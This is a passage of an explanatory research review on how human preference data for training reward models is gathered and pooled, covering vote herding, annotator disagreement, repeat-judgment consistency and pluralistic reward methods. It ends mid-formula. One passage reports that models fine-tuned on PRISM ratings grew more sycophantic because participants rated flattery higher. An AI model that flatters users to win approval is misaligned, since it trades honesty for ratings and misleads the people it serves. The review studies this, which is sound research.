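The choice between votes and expert judgments would be a matter of cost if both measured the same quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. None of the judgments were made for research. Some are decisions by gatekeepers, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, and others are selections by experts, such as which papers won a prize. The rest are community votes, which here include citations and followers as well as upvotes.

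For each task, the researchers trained three models to predict which texts would succeed. One saw only the results of computer programs, which can check such things as whether code passes its tests. Another also saw an AI judge's ratings on written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story. The third read the text itself, together with the ratings where they helped. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The share of the predictable preference that can be put into words is then

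(AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with the full text − 0.5).

For upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, the criteria gave an AUC of 0.665 and the full text gave 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria achieved 57% of the full text's gain (0.165/0.292). A model can learn the remaining 43% from examples of popular stories, but the criteria miss it. After allowing for misleading features in the data, the researchers estimated the missing part at between 34% and 43%.

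The size of this gap depended on who was judging. Expert selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes were the hardest. For academic papers, written criteria accounted for 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. These differences are small, but the three kinds of judgment differed statistically significantly across 28 tasks (p = 0.011). The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (rank correlation 0.46).

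Spangher and colleagues connect this to Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which consists of norms that a group holds jointly and that change too often for anyone to write down. The number of voters might also matter for a simpler reason. A prize committee has to discuss its choice and often has official criteria, whereas nobody has to justify an upvote. A total of 5,000 upvotes combines the reasons of people who liked the ending, people who recognised a joke and people who had just read something similar, and a short list of criteria is unlikely to cover them all.

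Tasks with many judges differ from other tasks in several ways, so the correlation doesn't show that adding judges causes the gap. Stories on Reddit have large crowds, while patent applications have few examiners, and fiction might be harder to describe than patents no matter who judges it. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. Tasks that were easier to predict overall didn't have larger or smaller relative gaps. Better criteria and stronger AI judges closed little of the gap. Building separate models for different subfields, in case horror fans and comedy fans wanted opposite things, also closed little of it. That last check covers only groups that the researchers could identify from the texts, and it can't detect groups of voters who disagree about the same story, because the data don't include who cast each vote.

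With votes, the model that reads the full text can also learn features that attract readers without pleasing them more, since it can learn anything in the text that predicts a high total. Spangher and colleagues searched for misleading features and removed the effects of dozens of them, such as signs of when a text was posted. But a striking first line may both improve a story and persuade more people to open it, and analysis of the text alone cannot separate the two effects. On Reddit's jokes forum, the most predictive written criterion was whether a joke was likely to go viral, which is more a prediction about the crowd than a judgment of the joke.

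The criteria that predicted a paper's citations correlated only weakly with those that predicted its prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47). A reward model trained on citations would therefore reward different papers from one trained on prizes, even with unlimited data and no noise. On the mathematics site, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answers askers accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument reached about 0.65. Programs are poor at checking proofs written in ordinary prose, so askers may still care about correctness. Their preference for clear arguments may help explain why mathematics votes transferred so well in the WorldPM experiment, since that preference is useful in any subject.

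The gap matters in practice because many developers now train models with AI judges that follow written criteria. Spangher and colleagues compared a full-text model with a criteria-based model on groups of competing texts from which people had favoured one. When the two models disagreed about which paper was the most cited, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often. When they disagreed about which paper a conference had singled out for a special presentation, the ratio was only 1.3. So if the aim is to reproduce people's judgment, replacing a crowd's votes with a list of criteria loses more than replacing an expert panel's choices. Whether a developer should want to reproduce the crowd's judgment depends on what else influenced it.

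### Herding and exposure

Most forums show people a reply's current score before they vote on it. If the score influences them, later votes partly repeat earlier ones. Ordinary vote data can't show how much this happens, because a reply with a high score may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) planted votes on randomly chosen comments, so a difference in later voting could not come from the comments' quality. Stanford cites this experiment in warning users of its dataset that a high score makes further upvotes more likely, so Reddit totals may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. It adds that nobody knows whether this herding changes a person's preference permanently or only temporarily.

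An extreme case shows how herding can distort a dataset. Two equally good comments start with one point each, and 100 voters ignore the text. Each voter upvotes one of the two, with a probability proportional to its current score. If the first few votes happen to favour one comment, later voters are more likely to choose it too. Under this process, called Pólya's urn, every division of the 100 votes, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. About two-thirds of the time, one comment gets at least twice as many votes as the other. If the voters had tossed fair coins instead, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

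Real voters read the comments, so herding must be weaker in practice than in this example. But the example shows why a wide margin is poor protection against herding. A filter that keeps only pairs with a two-to-one ratio removes nearly all the pairs in which independent voters were indifferent, but keeps most of the pairs in which voters copied one another.

Herding also interacts with exposure. Sites commonly show high-scoring replies first, so a reply with an early lead gets more readers, and those readers see a higher score. Rosset and colleagues mention earlier research in which an answer's position on the page affects its votes and popular answers become more popular regardless of their quality. The Stanford rule offers some protection against both effects, because the later comment starts with less exposure and a lower score. Once it has overtaken the earlier comment, though, both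 effects widen its lead.

Errors in votes matter more when they correlate with something visible in the text. If chance alone decides which of two equal comments gets ahead, the errors cancel out over many pairs, and the reward model learns a score gap near zero. But people who reply within minutes, for example, tend to write short comments. If early comments get more votes for being early, a reward model trained without timestamps can't represent the real cause, and will learn to score short comments higher. If long comments get more votes because they take up more of the screen and catch the eye, it will learn to score long comments higher.

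### The people behind the votes

Any win rate depends on the population the voters come from. According to Stanford, Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and no demographic figures exist for individual subreddits. The dataset's designers narrowed the selection further by choosing large, well-moderated forums where people value helpful answers, and by starting with each forum's thousand highest-scoring posts. A post needed a score of at least 10, and each comment at least one upvote. The dataset therefore excludes comments that readers disliked or ignored, although a chatbot may well produce answers like them.

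Only readers who care enough to click cast votes, so the voters on a page are not a random sample of its readers, and different people may have voted on each reply. In a thread about reducing the sugar in cakes, the vote totals may measure only one side's enthusiasm, because people who already use less sugar upvote every comment that agrees with them, while a professional baker who disagrees leaves without voting.

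Voters also reward different things on different forums. Stanford notes that the comment with the higher score isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments give no sources. The history forum is an exception because its moderators expect citations, so votes there record readers' preferences among replies that the moderators have already approved. Stack Exchange is also strictly moderated, and Wang and colleagues credit this for the quality of its data. A model trained on such a site therefore learns partly from a small group of moderators and the rules they enforce.

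Most of the pairs also rest on few votes. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have a single reply and most replies have fewer than 10 upvotes. A typical label may come from one reply having four votes and the other having two, which is closer to a couple of people's opinion than a crowd's. A label from a famous Reddit thread, by contrast, can reflect thousands of people.

### Weighting pairs by their vote counts

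VPO, the method of Cho and colleagues that turns two vote counts into a target probability, rests on a simple statistical model. Let θ be the probability that a person prefers the first comment. Before seeing any votes, assume that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. Then treat the v₁ and v₂ votes as independent choices between the two comments. The best estimate of θ, in the sense of having the smallest expected squared error, is

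(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The researchers used c = 1, which treats every value of θ as equally likely before any votes are counted. A larger c would pull the estimate closer to one half, and a confident estimate would require more votes. Setting c = 1 handles small samples well. Two votes against one give a target of 0.6, and 200 against 100 give 0.67.

The formula can't correct for exposure. When the counts are large, the score gap it asks for is about log(v₁/v₂). Since each total is the number of readers times the upvote rate,

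log(v₁/v₂) = log(e₁/e₂) + log(u₁/u₂).

The first term is the difference in exposure and the second is the difference in how much readers liked the comments. VPO adds the two. One thread in the Stanford data asks why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. The top comment has 6,018 votes and another has 21, so the formula gives a target score gap of 5.6. If a hundred times as many people read the top comment, which is plausible in a very popular thread, the difference in upvote rates would account for only about 1.1 of that gap.

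The 21-vote comment raises a different problem, since Cho and colleagues describe it as engaging but not a clear answer. It says that nerves are unevenly distributed and suggests searching for a picture of the "human homunculus". It beat a 9-vote comment that explained how wet hair insulates the scalp. Cho and colleagues' method lowers the target for that win from 1 to 0.69, which still rewards the 21-vote comment.

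VPO also can't detect herding. In the copying crowd described above, the probability that the next vote goes to the first comment is (v₁ + 1)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2), which is the formula with c = 1. A crowd that only copies produces the same distribution of vote counts as independent voters whose true preference is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the two crowds can't be distinguished from vote totals, however large the collection. The formula gives the best estimate of what people prefer if the voters are independent, but it describes only the crowd's own voting history if they are copying.

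Reddit's scoring method also discards information. The published score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, and Cho and colleagues use it directly in the formula. A comment with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes has a score of 11, the same as a comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. The formula gives this pair a target of 0.5, as if people were indifferent between a reply that divided its readers and one that a few people liked and nobody downvoted.

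Weighting by margin also strengthens any other feature that correlates with a large margin. In the Reddit data, comments that won by a large margin were about 15% longer than those that won by a small one, and models trained with VPO wrote longer answers than models trained without it. In a second dataset, scored by GPT-4, the clear winners were shorter, and VPO made the answers shorter. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the method learns more from pairs with a clear winner, as intended. It does follow the margins, but if longer comments win by more because they are easier to notice, the language model will still learn to write longer answers.

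To separate these causes, a developer would need to know how many people saw each reply, where it appeared and what score it showed at the time, and which of those people voted on both replies. The companies that run the forums could record all of this, but the public data that Askell and colleagues, Stanford and the Qwen team used contain little more than the text, the time of posting and the total score.

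## How much people disagree and whether the disagreement is stable

Researchers can ask a paid annotator the same question twice to find out whether people who disagree have different tastes or are just inconsistent. They can't do this with vote totals, which don't show who voted. Pooling is harmless when disagreement is random error around a shared preference, because the errors average out. But if the disagreement reflects lasting differences, a model trained on pooled scores will keep giving some people answers they don't want.

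### Separating noise from taste

Suppose two randomly chosen people who compare answers A and B agree 60% of the time. This happens when about 72% of choices favour A, since 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60. That 72% could come from a noisy population, where everyone picks A with probability 0.72, or from a divided one, where 72% of people always pick A and 28% always pick B.

| | Noisy population | Divided population |
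|---|---|---|
| Two people agree with each other | 60% | 60% |
| One person agrees with herself when asked again | 60% | 100% |
| Best prediction of her choice, given her past choices on similar pairs | 72% right | 100% right |

The last row assumes that each person in the divided population has the same taste on all similar pairs.

As before, one label per person can't distinguish the two populations, but a second label can. If all the judgments are independent, then

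P(a person agrees with herself) − P(two people agree) = 2 · Var(p_i),

where p_i is again the probability that person i picks A, and Var(p_i) is its variance across people. The difference is 0 in the noisy population and 0.4 in the divided one.

Repeating a question shows whether a user's preference lasts, but not whether it extends to other answers. An individual reward model has to score answers the user has never seen, so a third test uses her past choices to predict new ones. Her past choices should predict them better than another person's would.

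People may remember their first answer when asked again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They can also be consistent for reasons other than taste. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two annotators who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, but the developer should clarify the instructions before training a separate model for each annotator.

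A stable average doesn't show whether people disagree because of noise or taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves matched with a reliability of about 0.97. Two large random halves of the divided population would match just as well, because 72% of the people in each half would choose A.

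### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been available only in pooled form. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each answer from 1 to 5. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

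A pair counts as contested if even one annotator disagrees with the rest, so occasional mistakes can produce a high rate of contested pairs. If four annotators each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time, they will disagree on 34% of pairs. Occasional mistakes less convincingly explain the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

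To find the causes, three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset. They allowed for more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

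In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators to explain their choices or judge the pairs again. We therefore don't know whether someone who preferred the long answer would still prefer it on another day.

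They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, some on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Even the models trained on every label predicted similar score gaps for contested pairs and pairs on which people agreed, although in theory a pair that divides people evenly should get a gap near zero. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's pooled numerical ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides. For the Bradley-Terry models, using small score gaps to identify strongly contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49.

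Training on every label made the models less decisive on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic on majority labels.

The models may have failed to pick out contested pairs because they had to judge each new pair by its resemblance to others. If most annotators like longer answers, the model learns to favour length, and a contested pair with one long and one short answer looks much like a pair that annotators agreed on. The small sample of four annotators also makes the test harder. If 70% of people prefer A, a panel of four will be unanimous for A 24% of the time and split evenly 26% of the time, so similar pairs can end up in different categories by chance.

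The text of an answer still gives some indication of how much people will disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict how widely people's ratings of an answer would vary. The best of these had an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which answer people chose about as accurately as ordinary reward models, or slightly less so.

Reward models also track opinion less well when a prompt has several good answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The test covered only 150 pairs and used three people's guesses instead of a survey.

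### PRISM and people in 75 countries

Most preference datasets contain little information about the people who did the judging. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The recruits included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI system to behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied to the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants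 the number.

The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Identity had some effect on what people talked about. Older participants, for example, discussed elections and travel more often. Of the relationships between identity and topic that Kirk and colleagues tested, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. But people of different backgrounds often asked the same things. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants, for example, wrote almost identical prompts asking whether God exists. Ratings still differed between people who had asked the same question, so different questions don't fully explain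 their disagreement. PRISM wasn't designed to have people rate the same answers twice, so some of the disagreement could come from inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A model with 45% of first choices could still beat each rival in a direct comparison.

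Model rankings also varied by region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. However, Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

### Community Alignment and differences within countries

Meta's project started with a survey of nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such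 as traditional against secular, or economic and physical security against self-expression.

The study found that preferences varied widely within every country and that their distributions looked similar across countries. But this comparison leaves out choices of the default answer, and countries differed considerably in how often people chose it. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians 35%.

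The variation within countries is also partly noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two main scales, or roughly seven per scale if evenly divided. If the default choices are excluded, a typical American's position on each scale is based on about three answers. Someone who picked at random three times would average exactly "balanced" only 26% of the time. The survey would therefore have found a wide spread even if nobody had a lasting preference. Testing this would require comparing each person's answers on half the prompts with their answers on the other half.

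The Community Alignment dataset, which Meta collected after the survey, is much better suited to such tests. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about a choice and see how the same people chose on other prompts. Unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, the annotators were told to rely only on their own opinions.

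Meta also changed how the answers were produced, because people can't reveal a disagreement if all the options are alike. When the researchers sampled four answers from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one expressing traditional values. Asking the model to write several answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The disagreement in a dataset therefore depends partly on how its designers chose the answers, and a high rate of agreement may only mean that the answers were too similar.

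The annotators don't fully represent their countries. All of them needed some English, 69% of those in India were men, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

### Asking the same person again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written using personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks her favourite answer 80% of the time would be about this consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

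Participants were more consistent when they had originally called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). Theories that infer the strength of a preference from its consistency assume this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Subtraction also can't separate noise from taste in this study, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no two people judged the same pair.

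Consistency varies widely between people. For *DRACULA* (2026), users selected the actions they wanted an AI research assistant to take, and later made the selections again. The overlap between the two sets of selections was 0.67 overall, where 1 means identical, and ranged from 0.43 to 0.95 for individual users. Some changes had good reasons. One user first wanted a report to begin with definitions because they suited its audience, but later left them out because the user already knew them. A reward model that didn't know who the report was for would treat this change as noise, when the cause was hidden context.

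Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 accidental repeats in PRISM, where one person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Forty-four of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. The researchers classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One of those 14 was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive and received scores of 87 and 54. These shares apply only to the inconsistent ratings. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, so a greeting might deserve a higher score next to three poor replies than next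 to three warmer greetings.

Wording can cause inconsistency too. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0.

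Pooling would remove such errors if they were symmetric, but the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the pooled result. A simpler possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour strict ones, whether or not the strict ones judged better.

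People's general views about AI seem more stable than their ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants nearly two years later. Daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their original description of how an AI system should behave still reflected their preferences. Their agreement is weaker evidence of stability than making the same choice again would be, since people may readily endorse their own words. In the original study, such general statements also correlated only weakly with people's judgments of actual answers.

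Even within one session, people's stated preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. The returning participants talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model also ranked first 69% of the time. A system that predicts a person's top-ranked model 69% of the time may therefore be as accurate as that person's own ratings.

### What groups, shared standards and past choices predict

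Groups can differ in their preferences even when group membership is a weak predictor of what an individual prefers. If two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer option A, knowing a person's group raises the accuracy of guessing their choice from 50% to 60%. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in people's choices.

A richer profile helps somewhat. *PRISM-X* gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values, stated preferences and transcripts of their four conversations. GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings. Part of the improvement over guessing probably came from tastes most participants shared, such as a liking for longer answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none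 of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so demographics are also a poor way to identify unreliable annotators.

There is good evidence that people share many standards. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation across individuals. They asked GPT-4o to suggest why Arena users had preferred the winning answer in each of 18,319 choices. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different reasons and grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

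In a separate check, 50 people looked at some of the same choices and selected plausible reasons for them from a list. They selected "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time, which suggests that the categories cover most of what matters to people. If so, an individual reward model might need to learn only about 21 numbers per user, one weight for each category.

The 89% is the share of suggested reasons that fall into the 21 categories. It doesn't measure differences between people, because the analysis never compares one identified user with another. Two people can care about the same things and still make opposite choices. Almost everyone wants accuracy, but thoroughness and conciseness often conflict, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. The finding supports a short list of qualities that people care about, but people could still differ greatly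 in how they weigh them.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether a person's past judgments predict their new ones by giving a language model examples of one annotator's judgments and asking it to predict others. With eight examples, the model correctly predicted 50.1% of the annotator's harmlessness judgments and 52.5% of their helpfulness judgments. When the examples came from another annotator, accuracy fell to 46.0% and 48.3%. Annotators in this dataset therefore do have individual tastes, but the model could learn only a little about them from eight examples.

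The majority label of three annotators matched an individual's own label far more often, about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the individual is one of the three. Even if every item split 2–1, the majority label would match 67% of the individual labels. The 80% figure implies that the three annotators were unanimous on about 40% of the items that had a majority. The majority label also comes from people who judged the item directly, whereas the language model had to both assess the item and predict the annotator's opinion of it.

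### Choices in a single session

Most of these studies record what people think of a text soon after they read it. Kirk and colleagues warn that such preferences may conflict with a person's own interests, for example if she wants a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. In PRISM, the models were also instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge long explanations or extended work.

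*PRISM-X* found that models fine-tuned on PRISM ratings scored half a point higher for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10, than models without this training. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Kirk and colleagues raise concerns about the long-term effects but didn't measure them. A repeat test wouldn't reveal the problem with rewarding sycophancy, since someone who enjoys flattery may choose it just as reliably the second time.

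## Experiments with models of groups and of individual users

A single score per answer can't represent lasting differences between people. To represent them, a developer can fit a range of scores to each answer, keep several reward models that disagree, or give each user their own model. The first option works with anonymous comparisons, while the last needs a record of who made each choice and enough choices from each person to learn from.

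### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who stated the Borda result for RLHF, also proposed a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, meant to cover the utilities that different people get from the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes two versions. One fits a normal distribution to each answer y, with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The other divides the score scale into evenly spaced values and fits a probability to each.

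For the normal version, the loss on a recorded comparison is

−log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from the chosen answer's distribution is higher than a random draw from the rejected answer's. The second version calculates the same probability by adding up all the pairs of values in which the chosen answer is higher, and counts ties as half.

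Anonymous comparisons contain some information about how much people's scores for an answer vary. Suppose answers A, B and C have mean scores of 0, 1 and −1. If all three have a standard deviation of 0.5, A beats C 92% of the time and loses to B equally often. If only A's standard deviation rises to 5, A beats C 58% of the time and B 42% of the time. An answer that some people love and others hate wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad answers, and a single score per answer cannot reproduce that pattern.

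The method assumes that the two draws are independent, but someone who loves jokes will love both of two joking answers. Comparing two joking answers therefore reveals little about how much people disagree about jokes. That disagreement shows up only when joking answers are compared with serious ones.

To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s(y)²]).

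The r² is the share of the variation in utility that the text of the answer accounts for. The researchers tested it on Anthropic's early preference data, in which workers judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which of the two a worker was judging. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. With the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² for the mixture, but they differ by about 0.25 on the same single-purpose data, so a developer can learn little from one r² on its own.

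They also scored pairs that each contained a safe and an unsafe answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The categorical model did worse when they ranked answers by mean score (32.1%), but better when they ranked them by the first percentile of each answer's score distribution (13.4%). An unsafe answer often looks good to people judging helpfulness and bad to people judging harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its first percentile is low. The categorical model's first-percentile ranking agreed with workers' helpfulness judgments 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. For the normal-distribution model, ranking by the first percentile instead of the mean reduced the share of pairs in which the unsafe answer ranked higher from 30.5% to 20.3%.

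The cautious ranking protects minorities from harm but doesn't secure benefits for them. It would reject an answer that slightly pleases most people and badly hurts one in twenty. It would also reject the paragraph about the Pell Grant, because the first percentile of that paragraph's distribution is the small loss to richer students. The distribution shows that people disagree about the paragraph, but not which students want it.

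### Several reward models at once

A developer can instead keep several ordinary reward models, each with a weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer each answer matches the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer A to B, then models with 70% of the total weight should score A above B. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

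In the earlier five-person example, two reward models can reproduce every win rate exactly. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

A real population has many more rankings, but a fairly small set can approximate them. One way to build such a set is to draw k people at random and make a reward model that matches each one's preferences. On a pair where A has win rate w, the share of these models that score A higher has an average squared error of w(1−w)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error is no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/error. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every win rate known, so they use an approximate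 method. It fits the first model to the observed vote shares, fits each later model to the remaining error, and readjusts the weights each time.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair. One dataset used scores from models instead of people. They compared the results with the best possible reward model that only picks a winner. If people split 63–37, the average split in MultiPref, such a model has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.14. Sets of two to four models had lower error than this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

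The benchmark is easier to beat than it seems. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can assign A a probability of 63%, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The result matters more for the language models trained on the reward models. Training a language model hard on one score makes it give the majority's answer almost every time, whereas training a separate language model on each reward model would keep the minority's answer in use.

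Calibration doesn't identify the real groups in a population, either. Two equally weighted models, one ranking three answers A, B, C and the other ranking them C, B, A, are calibrated to both of the earlier populations that split 50–50 on every pair. But in one of those populations a third of the people like B best, and neither model ranks B first.

A developer could use such a set by showing a user several answers, letting her pick a model, or choosing a model at random according to the weights. Random choice keeps the variety but often gives a user another group's model. If two groups make up 60% and 40% of users, a user would get her own group's model only 52% of the time on average.

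### Clusters and known groups

If the data record who made each choice, a developer can look for groups directly. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that trains several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices.

Clustering works well when the groups are distinct. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 liked concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices, and separate models for three clusters predicted 67.9%. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for two of the groups and by 7 for the third.

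The gain almost disappeared with real people. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. The pooled model was right 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did barely better than guessing, and a model that had learned so little about the workers' shared preferences was unlikely to learn how they differed. The result is therefore weak evidence about clustering of any kind.

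Groups that a developer defines in advance did better in the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues. Nash learning on pooled comparisons raised the average benefit for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The average worst-group distortion, where lower is better, was 1.28 with pooled training, 1.12 with the four coffees handed out at random, and 1.08 with their method for overlapping groups. The worst-off group would therefore have done better with no training than with pooled training.

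### Bias from pooling and error from scarce data

A model of a smaller group fits its members better but has less data to learn from. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Pooling causes bias because it replaces each person's taste with the average, while learning from one person's choices alone causes variance because a model based on so few choices depends heavily on chance.

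Suppose a developer wants to predict how often each user will choose the shorter of two answers. The average is 60%, with a standard deviation across users of 20 percentage points. Using this average to predict any one user's rate is typically wrong by 20 points, even if it comes from a million people's data. An estimate based only on n of one user's own choices has an average squared error of 0.20/n, so its typical error is 45 points after one choice, 20 after five and 10 after twenty.

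A weighted average of the two is better than either:

estimate = (5 × 0.60 + number of times she chose the shorter answer) / (5 + n).

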